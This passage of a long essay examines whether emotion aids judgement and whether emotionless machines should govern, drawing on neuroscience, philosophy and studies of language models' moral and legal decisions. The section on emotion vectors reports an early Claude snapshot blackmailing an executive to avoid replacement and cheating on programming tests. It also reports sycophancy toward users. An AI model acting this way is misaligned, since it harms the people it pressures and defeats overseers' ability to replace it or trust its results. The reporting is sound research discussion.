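Damasio's group devised the Iowa gambling task to measure the problem in a laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the payoffs, which work out as follows.

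| Decks | Win per card | Wins over ten cards | Penalties over ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | $250 gain |

Nobody tells the players any of this. Healthy people usually start with decks A and B, which pay more, and move to C and D as the penalties mount. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep drawing from A and B.

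The task became famous in 1997, when Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*. They measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated during the game, and stopped it at intervals to ask what the players thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. Three of the healthy players never worked it out but chose well anyway, while three of the patients worked it out and still chose badly. It looked as though feeling was guiding the good choices, and knowledge was neither necessary nor sufficient for making them.

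Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the healthy players knew more than the experimenters had noticed. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they thought Bechara's open-ended questions were too vague to bring the knowledge out. They asked players to rate every deck, explain the rating, and estimate the deck's average result and the number of losses in ten cards. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices. A later experiment, *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, also found that learning followed what players knew rather than differences in their bodily reactions to the decks.

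The order of the cards is a further complication. Decks A and B are the best until their penalties begin, so a player has to learn to prefer them and then reverse that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that when they rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, ventromedial patients did as well as healthy people. The patients' trouble with the original order may have been in unlearning their first preference. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, also challenges the hypothesis, arguing that there is strong evidence against the body having an important part in producing emotions.

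The gambling task is therefore much weaker evidence that emotion helps judgement than its fame suggests. Elliot's case is harder to dismiss, because he had plainly lost something other than intelligence. But his injury may have damaged several abilities at once, causing his flat feelings and his bad decisions separately.

### Knowing and caring

Patients with the same kind of damage also give unusual answers to some moral questions. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave six of them a set of dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill everyone they find, a baby starts to cry, and the only way to keep it quiet is to smother it. The patients approved of such acts more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. These answers are "utilitarian" because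 they favour the best total result. On dilemmas that stirred less emotion, the patients answered like everyone else, and they also agreed that harming someone for mere convenience is wrong.

Findings from other groups fit the idea that most people hold back because they are averse to harming. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, rejected harming even one person more often than healthy people did. Measurements of their skin also showed more emotional arousal. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) reports that 20 people with alcohol dependence were more willing to accept harming someone, as Koenigs's patients were.

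This does not show that the patients with ventromedial damage judged worse. A utilitarian would say they got the hard cases right, and governments have to trade some lives against others whenever they ration medicine. The way a person reaches the answer is what matters. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* explains that a person may approve of the sacrifice because they reasoned past a strong feeling, or because the feeling was weak to begin with. The first kind of official would presumably still look for a way to spare the baby.

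The patients are also a poor model of a machine without emotions, because they still had some. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had such patients play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, and so lost money. They seem to have lost some of their guilt and compassion but still got angry, which would be a bad combination in a ruler.

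Psychopaths, who persistently lack guilt and empathy, offer another test. Researchers dispute whether they lack moral knowledge or merely don't care. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave offenders a task that young children pass. Most people think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class would be fine with permission. The psychopaths among the offenders didn't draw this distinction, which suggested that people need emotion to learn it. Oddly, they treated the rule against talking as just as binding as the one against hitting. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed.

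To get round this, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners in advance that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores then identified those acts about as well as the others did. But *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the hint made the task easier, and that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. The part of the psychopathy score that measures emotional deficits still predicted worse performance, as Blair would expect.

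Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser took the opposing view in a 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. The psychopathic offenders they studied judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites later work that supports them, in which people with psychopathic traits differed from others more in what they would choose to do than in what they judged to be right. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, both views may be partly right. In an online study of American workers, some participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of social standards, they should have affected both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that knowledge and personal standards each played a part.

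If Blair is right, a machine without emotions might never properly learn the difference between what is wrong and what is merely against the rules. If Cima and her colleagues are right, it could learn the difference and still have no reason to act on it. Thierry's "perfect psychopath" would be of this second kind, and more moral instruction would not help.

### Emotion as evidence of what matters

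Even a ruler who cares has to notice what matters. In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), the philosopher Christine Tappolet argues that emotions are perceptions of value. Fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents it as black. Like perceptions, emotions arise unchosen and can persist even when we know better. A visitor on a glass floor may know that it is safe and still be afraid, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. On this theory, emotions are fallible evidence. An official who feels uneasy about refusing an asylum claim over a missed deadline may have noticed an injustice that she can't yet describe.

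Michael Brady, another philosopher, objects that we ask for reasons behind fear in a way that we don't ask for reasons behind seeing. If someone is asked why a dog is dangerous and answers "because I'm afraid of it", they have explained very little, and would do better to mention the growling. Brady concludes that emotion's main use is to keep our attention on something until we have found out whether the reasons are there. That is a smaller role than Tappolet gives it, but it would be enough to help the asylum official, whose difficulty is that her rules don't require her to look again.

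Martha Nussbaum goes further than Tappolet. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she argues that emotions *are* judgements that something outside a person's control matters a great deal to how their life goes. On this view, her grief for her mother consisted in fully accepting that someone irreplaceable had died. The visitor on the glass floor is a difficulty for her account, since he seems to judge that he is safe but is still afraid. If she is right, a machine could in principle have an emotion without a racing heart or a knot in the stomach. But it would need a life of its own that could go well or badly, which would be harder to build.

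Krause's *Civil Passions* argues that impartiality depends on feeling, although these theories might seem to count against emotion in public office, because impartial officials should ignore what matters to them personally. *How Deliberation Feels*, Krause's paper on the same theme, takes up another writer's example of two men arguing over whether to use "she" for people in general. One resists every argument about fairness until the other tells him that a gentleman would do it. He gives in because he cares about being a gentleman and about being consistent. Logic alone does not force him to, since he could live with the inconsistency or give up being a gentleman. Krause thinks reasons in politics work the same way. Appeals to liberty and equality persuade citizens who already want to live in a free and equal society.

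Krause also thinks that officials and citizens must be moved by other people's concerns as well as know about them. A firm opponent of abortion, for example, might imagine herself as a pregnant teenager, keep all her own convictions, and conclude only that she should avoid that situation. To keep feeling from becoming favouritism, Krause borrows two tests from Hume. People should consider the pleasures and pains of everyone affected instead of their own, and they should discount feelings that rest on prejudice or factual error.

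Krause argues that nobody can decide without feeling, but her evidence from studies of patients like Elliot is less secure than she thinks. Bloom's complaint about empathy also applies, because nobody can feel the pains of everyone a tax law affects. Krause allows people to fall back on inference and general rules in such cases, but much of their judgement is then calculation. Her distinction between an impartial judge and an indifferent one is sounder. An impartial judge has to care that everybody's interests count, and this concern is another of Hume's calm passions.

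Anger is the hardest emotion to defend as an aid to sound judgement. Nussbaum credits emotions with intelligence but thinks anger is nearly always mistaken. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that anger includes a wish to make the wrongdoer suffer. The angry person either imagines that this will undo the harm, which it won't, or wants to lower the wrongdoer's status, which she considers an unworthy aim. She makes an exception for "transition-anger", which is directed at preventing a repetition. She also argues that political anger alienates possible allies and makes conflicts worse.

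In *The Aptness of Anger*, Amia Srinivasan (2018) grants for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse, but denies that this settles whether people should be angry. If an unfaithful lover says, "You shouldn't get angry, because it will only make me cheat more," that may be true, but it does not answer the complaint. For Srinivasan, anger presents something as a moral wrong. It is apt only if the wrong is real, the angry person knows of it and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion to it. She also denies that anger must include a desire for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may only want the friend to recognise the betrayal.

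Srinivasan thinks apt anger is a way of appreciating injustice, and that it is valuable for its own sake, as appreciating beauty is. People who suffer injustice often have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation, and she counts having to make that choice as a further injustice. In *Aptness Isn't Enough*, Paytas (2022) replies that people should abandon anger even if it appraises wrongs accurately.

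Srinivasan's best example is a person who has all the correct moral beliefs and does everything that duty requires, but feels nothing about injustice. She says such a person lacks something, though they have done nothing wrong. The example also helps supporters of machine rule, because even if a machine like that lacked something valuable, nobody could point to a decision it had got wrong as a result.

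### What could replace emotion

The evidence from Elliot, the card players and the psychopaths concerns humans, and doesn't show that every decision-maker needs emotion to decide well. This is the most important objection to any defence of human rule that rests on emotion. In the gambling task, a card from deck A or B loses $25 on average, and a card from C or D gains $25. A very short program that sampled all four decks and kept a running average for each would come to choose C and D without any gut feelings. Supporters of machine rule can therefore accept that people need emotion and still argue for machines.

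They would then have to describe the replacement, and one medical attempt to replace a feeling suggests how hard it can be to find one that works. The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy, who lose sensation in their hands and feet and injure themselves without noticing. His team made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that sounded a warning. Patients who wanted to finish a job ignored it. The team then tried electric shocks, and patients switched the device off while they did things that would have triggered a shock. The sensors supplied the information that pain carries, but patients could still ignore it.

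In any replacement for emotion in government, knowing about a harm would have to affect the decision even when ignoring it would be more convenient. The psychopaths in Cima's study seem to lack this response. The replacement would also need goals and a way to rank them when they conflict. The card-playing program does well because someone has set dollars as its goal. Nobody can do the same for a bridge contract until someone has decided how many local jobs justify a higher price, and if Hume is right, reasoning about the bids cannot settle that. The system would also need a way to stop deliberating when further thought was no longer worth the delay, which Elliot often could not do.

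Emotion's role in noticing what needs attention may be the hardest to replace. The asylum official's unease makes her look again at a case that her rules treat as closed. A substitute for emotion would have to pick out such cases unprompted and give weight to considerations that nobody had thought to include in its instructions. Thierry's climate machine failed to do this with human survival. The substitute would also have to count the interests of affected people whom nobody had listed. It could improve on emotion in one respect, since a designer could try to make it respond only to the case, and not to unrelated events such as last Saturday's football.

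A system that did all this might count as having emotions, if emotion requires only appraising what matters and being ready to act on it. Premise 2 would then be false of any machine fit to govern. Even if emotion also requires feeling, supporters could no longer recommend the system simply because it has no feelings to cloud its decisions. They would have to show that it performs the functions of compassion, guilt and unease at least as well as a good official does.

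## Whether machines are free of emotion and of values

Premise 2, that machines decide without emotion, is clearly true of the card-playing program, which only keeps averages. It is much less clearly true of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which anyone proposing machine rule today probably has in mind.

### How a model learns about emotion

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each word that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run an enormous amount of human writing through the model. At each point, they compare its prediction with the word that actually follows and adjust the weights to make that word more likely.

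A language model learns about emotion without being explicitly taught, because it needs some grasp of emotion to predict human writing well. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Similarly, if a man in a story reads his dismissal letter and picks up the phone, what he says next depends on whether he is ashamed or furious, so training favours weights that detect the difference from earlier pages.

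After pretraining, the model can continue any kind of text, including a threat. In post-training, developers train it to play one character, usually a helpful assistant, partly by making the answers that people rate highly more likely. Developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining, including their emotional reactions. The company compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

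### Steering Claude

Anthropic's researchers looked for these patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that vary with what the text is about. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all the other emotions (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern specific to that emotion rather than to stories in general. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* compares these vectors to rulers, because researchers can use them to measure how strongly the model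 represents an emotion in any new text.

The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, before the model began its reply. The similarities among the vectors also roughly matched those among human emotions. The vectors differed mainly along a dimension from pleasant to unpleasant, which had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of the emotions.

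To test whether the vectors affected choices, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. The researchers then added a vector to the activations while the model read about an activity, a technique called steering. Adding the vector for a pleasant emotion strengthened the model's preference for the activity, so the vectors influenced its preferences as well as predicting them.

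Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one set of tests, an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of this was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to threaten the executive. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way cut it to zero. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

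The researchers saw the same pattern in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Adding "calm" reduced cheating. Reducing "calm" increased it and made the model's written reasoning frantic, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A minister could not infer from such a machine's calm, orderly explanation that its internal state was calm.

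The desperation results fit premise 1, since something like an emotion made decisions worse. But reducing the "nervous" vector also made decisions worse by increasing blackmail, as though the model had lost a reason to hesitate. Adding a kind emotion caused problems too. Williams notes that "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to tell people what they want to hear.

The study does not show that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The experiments measured activations and behaviour, which could be the same with or without feeling, so they are evidence only of functional emotions.

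### Replications and objections

Attempts to repeat the work have so far used much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested, but it measured changes in the emotion patterns, not in cheating or blackmail. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an attempt with Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, met nine of eleven criteria. Emotion vectors again predicted preferences, but steering had the reverse of the original effect. The evidence that models represent emotions is therefore fairly strong, whereas the blackmail and cheating results depend on Anthropic's own tests of a model whose weights are not public.

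The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think "functional emotions" is too generous a name. They argue that emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the mind deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions. They think Claude's patterns partly perform the first function but not the second, because the model runs through the same fixed structure of calculations however active the "afraid" pattern is. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because those calculations give more weight to some parts of the text than to others, depending on the content. Researchers could therefore test whether fear narrows the model's focus.

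Williams, a philosopher, has a different doubt, which is that the patterns might be preferences, judgements that something is bad, or beliefs about what a character feels. An actor can keep track of an injured character's pain without being in pain. Anthropic's researchers found that the model used the same vectors for the assistant's emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, which fits this reading. If the patterns worked like pleasure and displeasure, "happy" and "sad" might be expected to push behaviour in opposite directions, but adding either one reduced blackmail.

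*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that models have a limited form of functional emotion but should not be credited with emotional character, the settled disposition that Aristotle's virtuous person has. Claude's vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting state. In one respect this is an advantage over the Louisiana judges, because a model that starts each case afresh carries over no mood from the last one. However, desperation did build up within a single long task.

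These critics dispute what the patterns are, but not that they change what the model does. The argument for machine rule requires decisions free of emotion's effects, and those effects can do harm even if the model is only playing a part, just as a blackmail letter harms its victim even if the sender was an actor playing a desperate man.

Supporters of machine rule could reply that engineers can measure and adjust a model's emotions, which nobody can do with a judge's. Anthropic suggests monitoring for spikes of desperation as an early warning. This would be a real advantage, but it is a different argument from premise 2, because supporters would be accepting that machines have functional emotions and claiming that these are easier to manage. Managing them may not be easy either. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express an emotion could teach it to hide the emotion without removing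 it.

### Dispassion is not neutrality

A machine with no functional emotions would still not be neutral. Any system that chooses between options has to rank them by some standard, whether a formula someone wrote or tendencies left by training. If Hume was right, reasoning alone can't supply that standard. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank's system for judging who is creditworthy. The bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about accuracy, and so have the system turn away some people who would have repaid, even though the result looks like an objective measurement to rejected applicants.

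Suppose a region has €10 million a year to spend on ambulances. Its city has a million people, 200 of whom die each year because help arrives too late. Its mountain villages have 100,000 people, 60 of whom die this way each year. Each million euros saves ten lives a year in the city but only four in the villages, where the distances are longer. The region asks two programs how to divide the money, and neither has anything like an emotion. One is set to minimise total deaths, and the other to minimise the risk of death in whichever area is more dangerous.

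| | No new money | Minimise total deaths | Minimise the highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the city | €0 | €10 million | €0 |
| Spending in the villages | €0 | €0 | €10 million |
| City deaths | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Village deaths | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 260 | 160 | 220 |
| City deaths per 100,000 people | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Village deaths per 100,000 people | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The programs reach opposite decisions, though both calculate correctly. Minimising total deaths leaves a villager six times as likely to die as someone in the city. Minimising the highest risk makes the two areas equally safe but results in 60 more deaths a year. Better data about ambulances wouldn't show which decision is right.

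A compromise has the same problem. Suppose a third program counts each village death as *w* city deaths. A million euros then does 10 units of good in the city and 4*w* in the villages, so the money goes to the city if *w* is below 2.5 and to the villages if it is above. Somebody has to choose *w*, and setting it to 1 is also a choice. Supporters of machine rule may say that parliament should choose *w*, but then parliament would be deciding the question that divides the region and leaving only the arithmetic to the machine.

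Most real systems have no single number that parliament could set. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned its priorities from a professional ethicist, who rated possible responses to a case on four duties, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm, and said which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could only approximate the views of the one it had. A language model learns from a vast number of writers and raters, which makes its priorities harder to trace to anyone but no more neutral.

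### How models judge moral questions

Training can produce tendencies that nobody chose. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published four experiments comparing moral decisions by people and language models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first, in which 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems, but in the dilemmas they tended strongly towards inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, and 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. People chose it about half the time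 in both cases.

The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

In the last experiment, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version that developers had trained to be a good chatbot had both biases, but the version with only pretraining had neither. The biases therefore seem to come from the stage when people reward the answers they like.

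Those four models are now old. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models, mostly small or dated, on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. The model must say whether to tell him to go ahead in the first version, and whether to stop him in the second. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. The models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of pairs, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. The model with the lowest rate had the opposite problem, answering "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs.

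A preference for inaction may not always be a mistake. Someone who believes that interfering needs more justification than standing back could answer "no" both times without contradicting themselves. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

A decision should not depend on how the form is worded. Suppose one benefits office asks its machine "Should we approve this claim?" and another asks "Should we reject this claim?" If the machine tends to answer "no" to both questions, the first office will turn down claims that the second would pay. This is the same kind of error the Louisiana judges made, but without emotion.

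Newer models still have this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials. He varied whether the question asked the model to approve or oppose, which answer came first, and what the answers were called. Every model's answers shifted with at least one of these, whatever its reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Anthropic steered, had the largest apparent bias when it answered without extended reasoning, mostly a pull towards the word "no". One version of GPT-5.6 would have passed a simple check that reverses the question, but it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, whatever the answers were called.

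Huang also found that the models' underlying views were fairly stable. When a second model classified their free-text decisions, the results agreed closely with their answers on rating scales. A government could therefore avoid much of the problem by asking for written decisions instead of a "yes" or "no". But it would have to know that the problem existed, and Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, concluded that even researchers had missed it in earlier work. They found that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

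### How people rate the advice

People nonetheless think highly of models' moral advice. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to assess advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, the participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

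Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. People who didn't know the source of the advice found the model's more useful in 57% of choices. A small panel of academics and clergy also leaned towards the model, but the margin could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 72.6% of participants preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. The figure fell to 53.2% among those who read both replies with the sources labelled, and to 46.3% among those who read them without labels.

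These ratings measure how good the advice seems, which may depend on how well it is written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT's moral reasoning above undergraduates'. Meincke and colleagues partly answer it by matching the style. But neither they nor Dillion's team could detect inconsistency, because a rater who sees one answer to one version of a question can't know whether rewording the question would have reversed the answer. GPT-4o, whose advice Dillion's raters preferred to Appiah's, was one of the four models in Cheung's first experiment.

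Flattery may also help chatbots seem rational and trustworthy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants found the chatbot more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. It endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Average donations were between £26 and £30 in all three groups, with no significant difference.

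When the researchers asked the chatbot directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. It is unclear which figure represents the model's own view. If a machine's values move this far towards those of the person talking to it, the officials who present cases to it would greatly influence its decisions.

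### Whether function is enough

Frank DeVita, a bioethicist at New York University, thinks no amount of training could give a machine what emotion and experience give people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, he argues that people acquire moral knowledge by living among others and learning how their conduct affects them. He imagines an emergency department after a motorway pile-up, where doctors revise their judgements of the facts and of what they owe each patient as more casualties arrive. He thinks this mixture of factual and moral judgement is too complex to compute.

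DeVita also describes an opposing view from the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who propose combining ethical rules with survey data on which features of a case people consider morally relevant, after removing the effects of bias. For a donated kidney, these features might include age, health and time on the waiting list, but not race. DeVita replies that collecting people's judgements in a data set doesn't make them right, and that knowing which features are relevant doesn't settle how much each should count. These are good objections, but they are about where moral weights come from, and they also apply to a person with a lifetime of relationships.

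DeVita's argument from lived experience is less convincing. A language model has no human relationships, but it has been trained on a vast written record of them, and DeVita doesn't show that this is useless. He also borrows a definition of affect from the philosopher Peter Railton, roughly the capacity to combine information and evaluation in a way that redirects thinking towards a challenge. That definition doesn't require a body or a childhood. DeVita's evidence that machines lack this capacity includes lawsuits over chatbots that, in his account, failed to protect suicidal or delusional users. These failures are serious, but they are failures of particular systems and don't show that no machine could ever have the capacity.

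On the other side, Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, compares emotion with memory. For a person, remembering is an experience. A laptop also has memory, in that it stores and retrieves information, and people accept calling this memory even though the laptop experiences nothing. If emotion can likewise be defined by what it does, a machine could have it without feeling. Goldenberg and Gross agree that neither a body nor conscious feeling is essential. They point out that a threatened group can show collective fear, in which its attention narrows and its decisions speed up, although the fear isn't located in any single body. They object that Claude performs too few of emotion's functions.

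If they are right, experiments could show whether a machine has what it needs. When a user asked Claude to help keep young, low-income, high-spending people engaged with a product, the "angry" vector became active as the model identified the harm. This somewhat resembles the asylum official's unease. A good test would be to suppress the vector and see whether the model still objected.

A machine that had something that functioned like compassion might well be prone to desperation too, because training on human writing seems to produce both. Engineers would have to weaken the desperation without losing the compassion. Even if they succeeded, compassion would not settle how to divide the ambulance money between the city and the villages, because the machine would have reason to feel compassion for people in both.

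## Mercy and restraint: people and language models compared

Premise 3 of the argument for machine rule predicts that a machine as capable as human leaders, but without their emotions, would make better decisions than they do. Researchers have tested language models on two kinds of decision in which emotion can lead people to depart from a rule or strategy. Sympathy for a defendant may make a judge more lenient than the law, and dread may stop a leader from escalating a nuclear crisis when strategy calls for it. People usually admire mercy and restraint, so if machines show less of them, anyone who accepts premise 3 has to explain why that is an improvement.

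### Equity and mercy

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10), Aristotle explains how a decision can depart from the law and still be just. Laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is right every time, so lawmakers write for the usual case, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. In an unusual case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. In the *Rhetoric*, he gives the example of a law against wounding with iron. The law can't list every size and shape of weapon, so its wording also covers a man who hits somebody while wearing a ring, though the lawmakers weren't thinking of rings.

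Equity in this sense doesn't obviously need emotion. The judge has to work out what the lawmaker would have wanted, and a language model can attempt that too. The harder part is recognising that a case is unusual when the words of the law plainly cover it.

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), Martha Nussbaum points out that the Greek word for equity, *epieikeia*, also means leniency, and that Aristotle's equitable person is both forgiving and attentive to detail. Looking closely at a case could also give a judge reasons to be harsher, and Nussbaum draws largely on Seneca to explain why attention and leniency go together. A judge who follows the whole story of how someone came to commit a crime learns about the poverty, bad luck or ill-treatment behind it, and recognises that most people, the judge included, might have gone wrong in the same circumstances. The judge still convicts, but softens the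 punishment. Nussbaum compares this to reading a novel, in which the reader follows a character's life from the inside and responds with feeling.

In *On Mercy*, which he wrote for the young Nero, Seneca praises mercy but treats pity as a weakness. His wise man helps people who are weeping but does not weep with them. If Seneca is right, a machine with no feelings could be merciful, provided it gave the defendant's history enough weight.

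Equity and mercy apply at different points in a case. Equity concerns whether the law, properly understood, covers what someone did. The man with the ring did nothing that the lawmakers meant to punish. Mercy affects the sentence of someone who is guilty, and sometimes the law allows for it. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder, partly because it didn't allow the defendant's character and record to be considered. Under a ruling like that, even a machine that followed the law strictly would have to consider them.

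### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested how much a defendant's portrayal and legal precedent influence real judges. They gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. Each judge saw one of four versions, which differed in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and in which side the precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point, favoured.

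The rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools and found the reverse. The students' decisions followed the precedent rather than their sympathies.

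In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the same case to GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the portrayal of the defendant did not. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

Posner and Saran also tried to steer GPT-4o away from formalism. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited, describes some of their attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary's inference is that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture.

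Language models probably aren't built to be formalist. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, some of them judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, but models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules, which a formalist system wouldn't do. People balanced law and justice, while the models hardly did. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

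This failing is more specific than a lack of mercy. Aristotle's judge must respect the law while also seeing where it goes wrong. The models could do either when asked but were poor at combining the two.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner gave a plausible explanation for the models' formalism. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he thinks AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which don't reveal what really moved the judges. The war-crimes experiment supports him. Anyone who read only the 31 judges' written reasons would conclude that they had based their decisions on the precedent, and language models learn from many documents of that kind.

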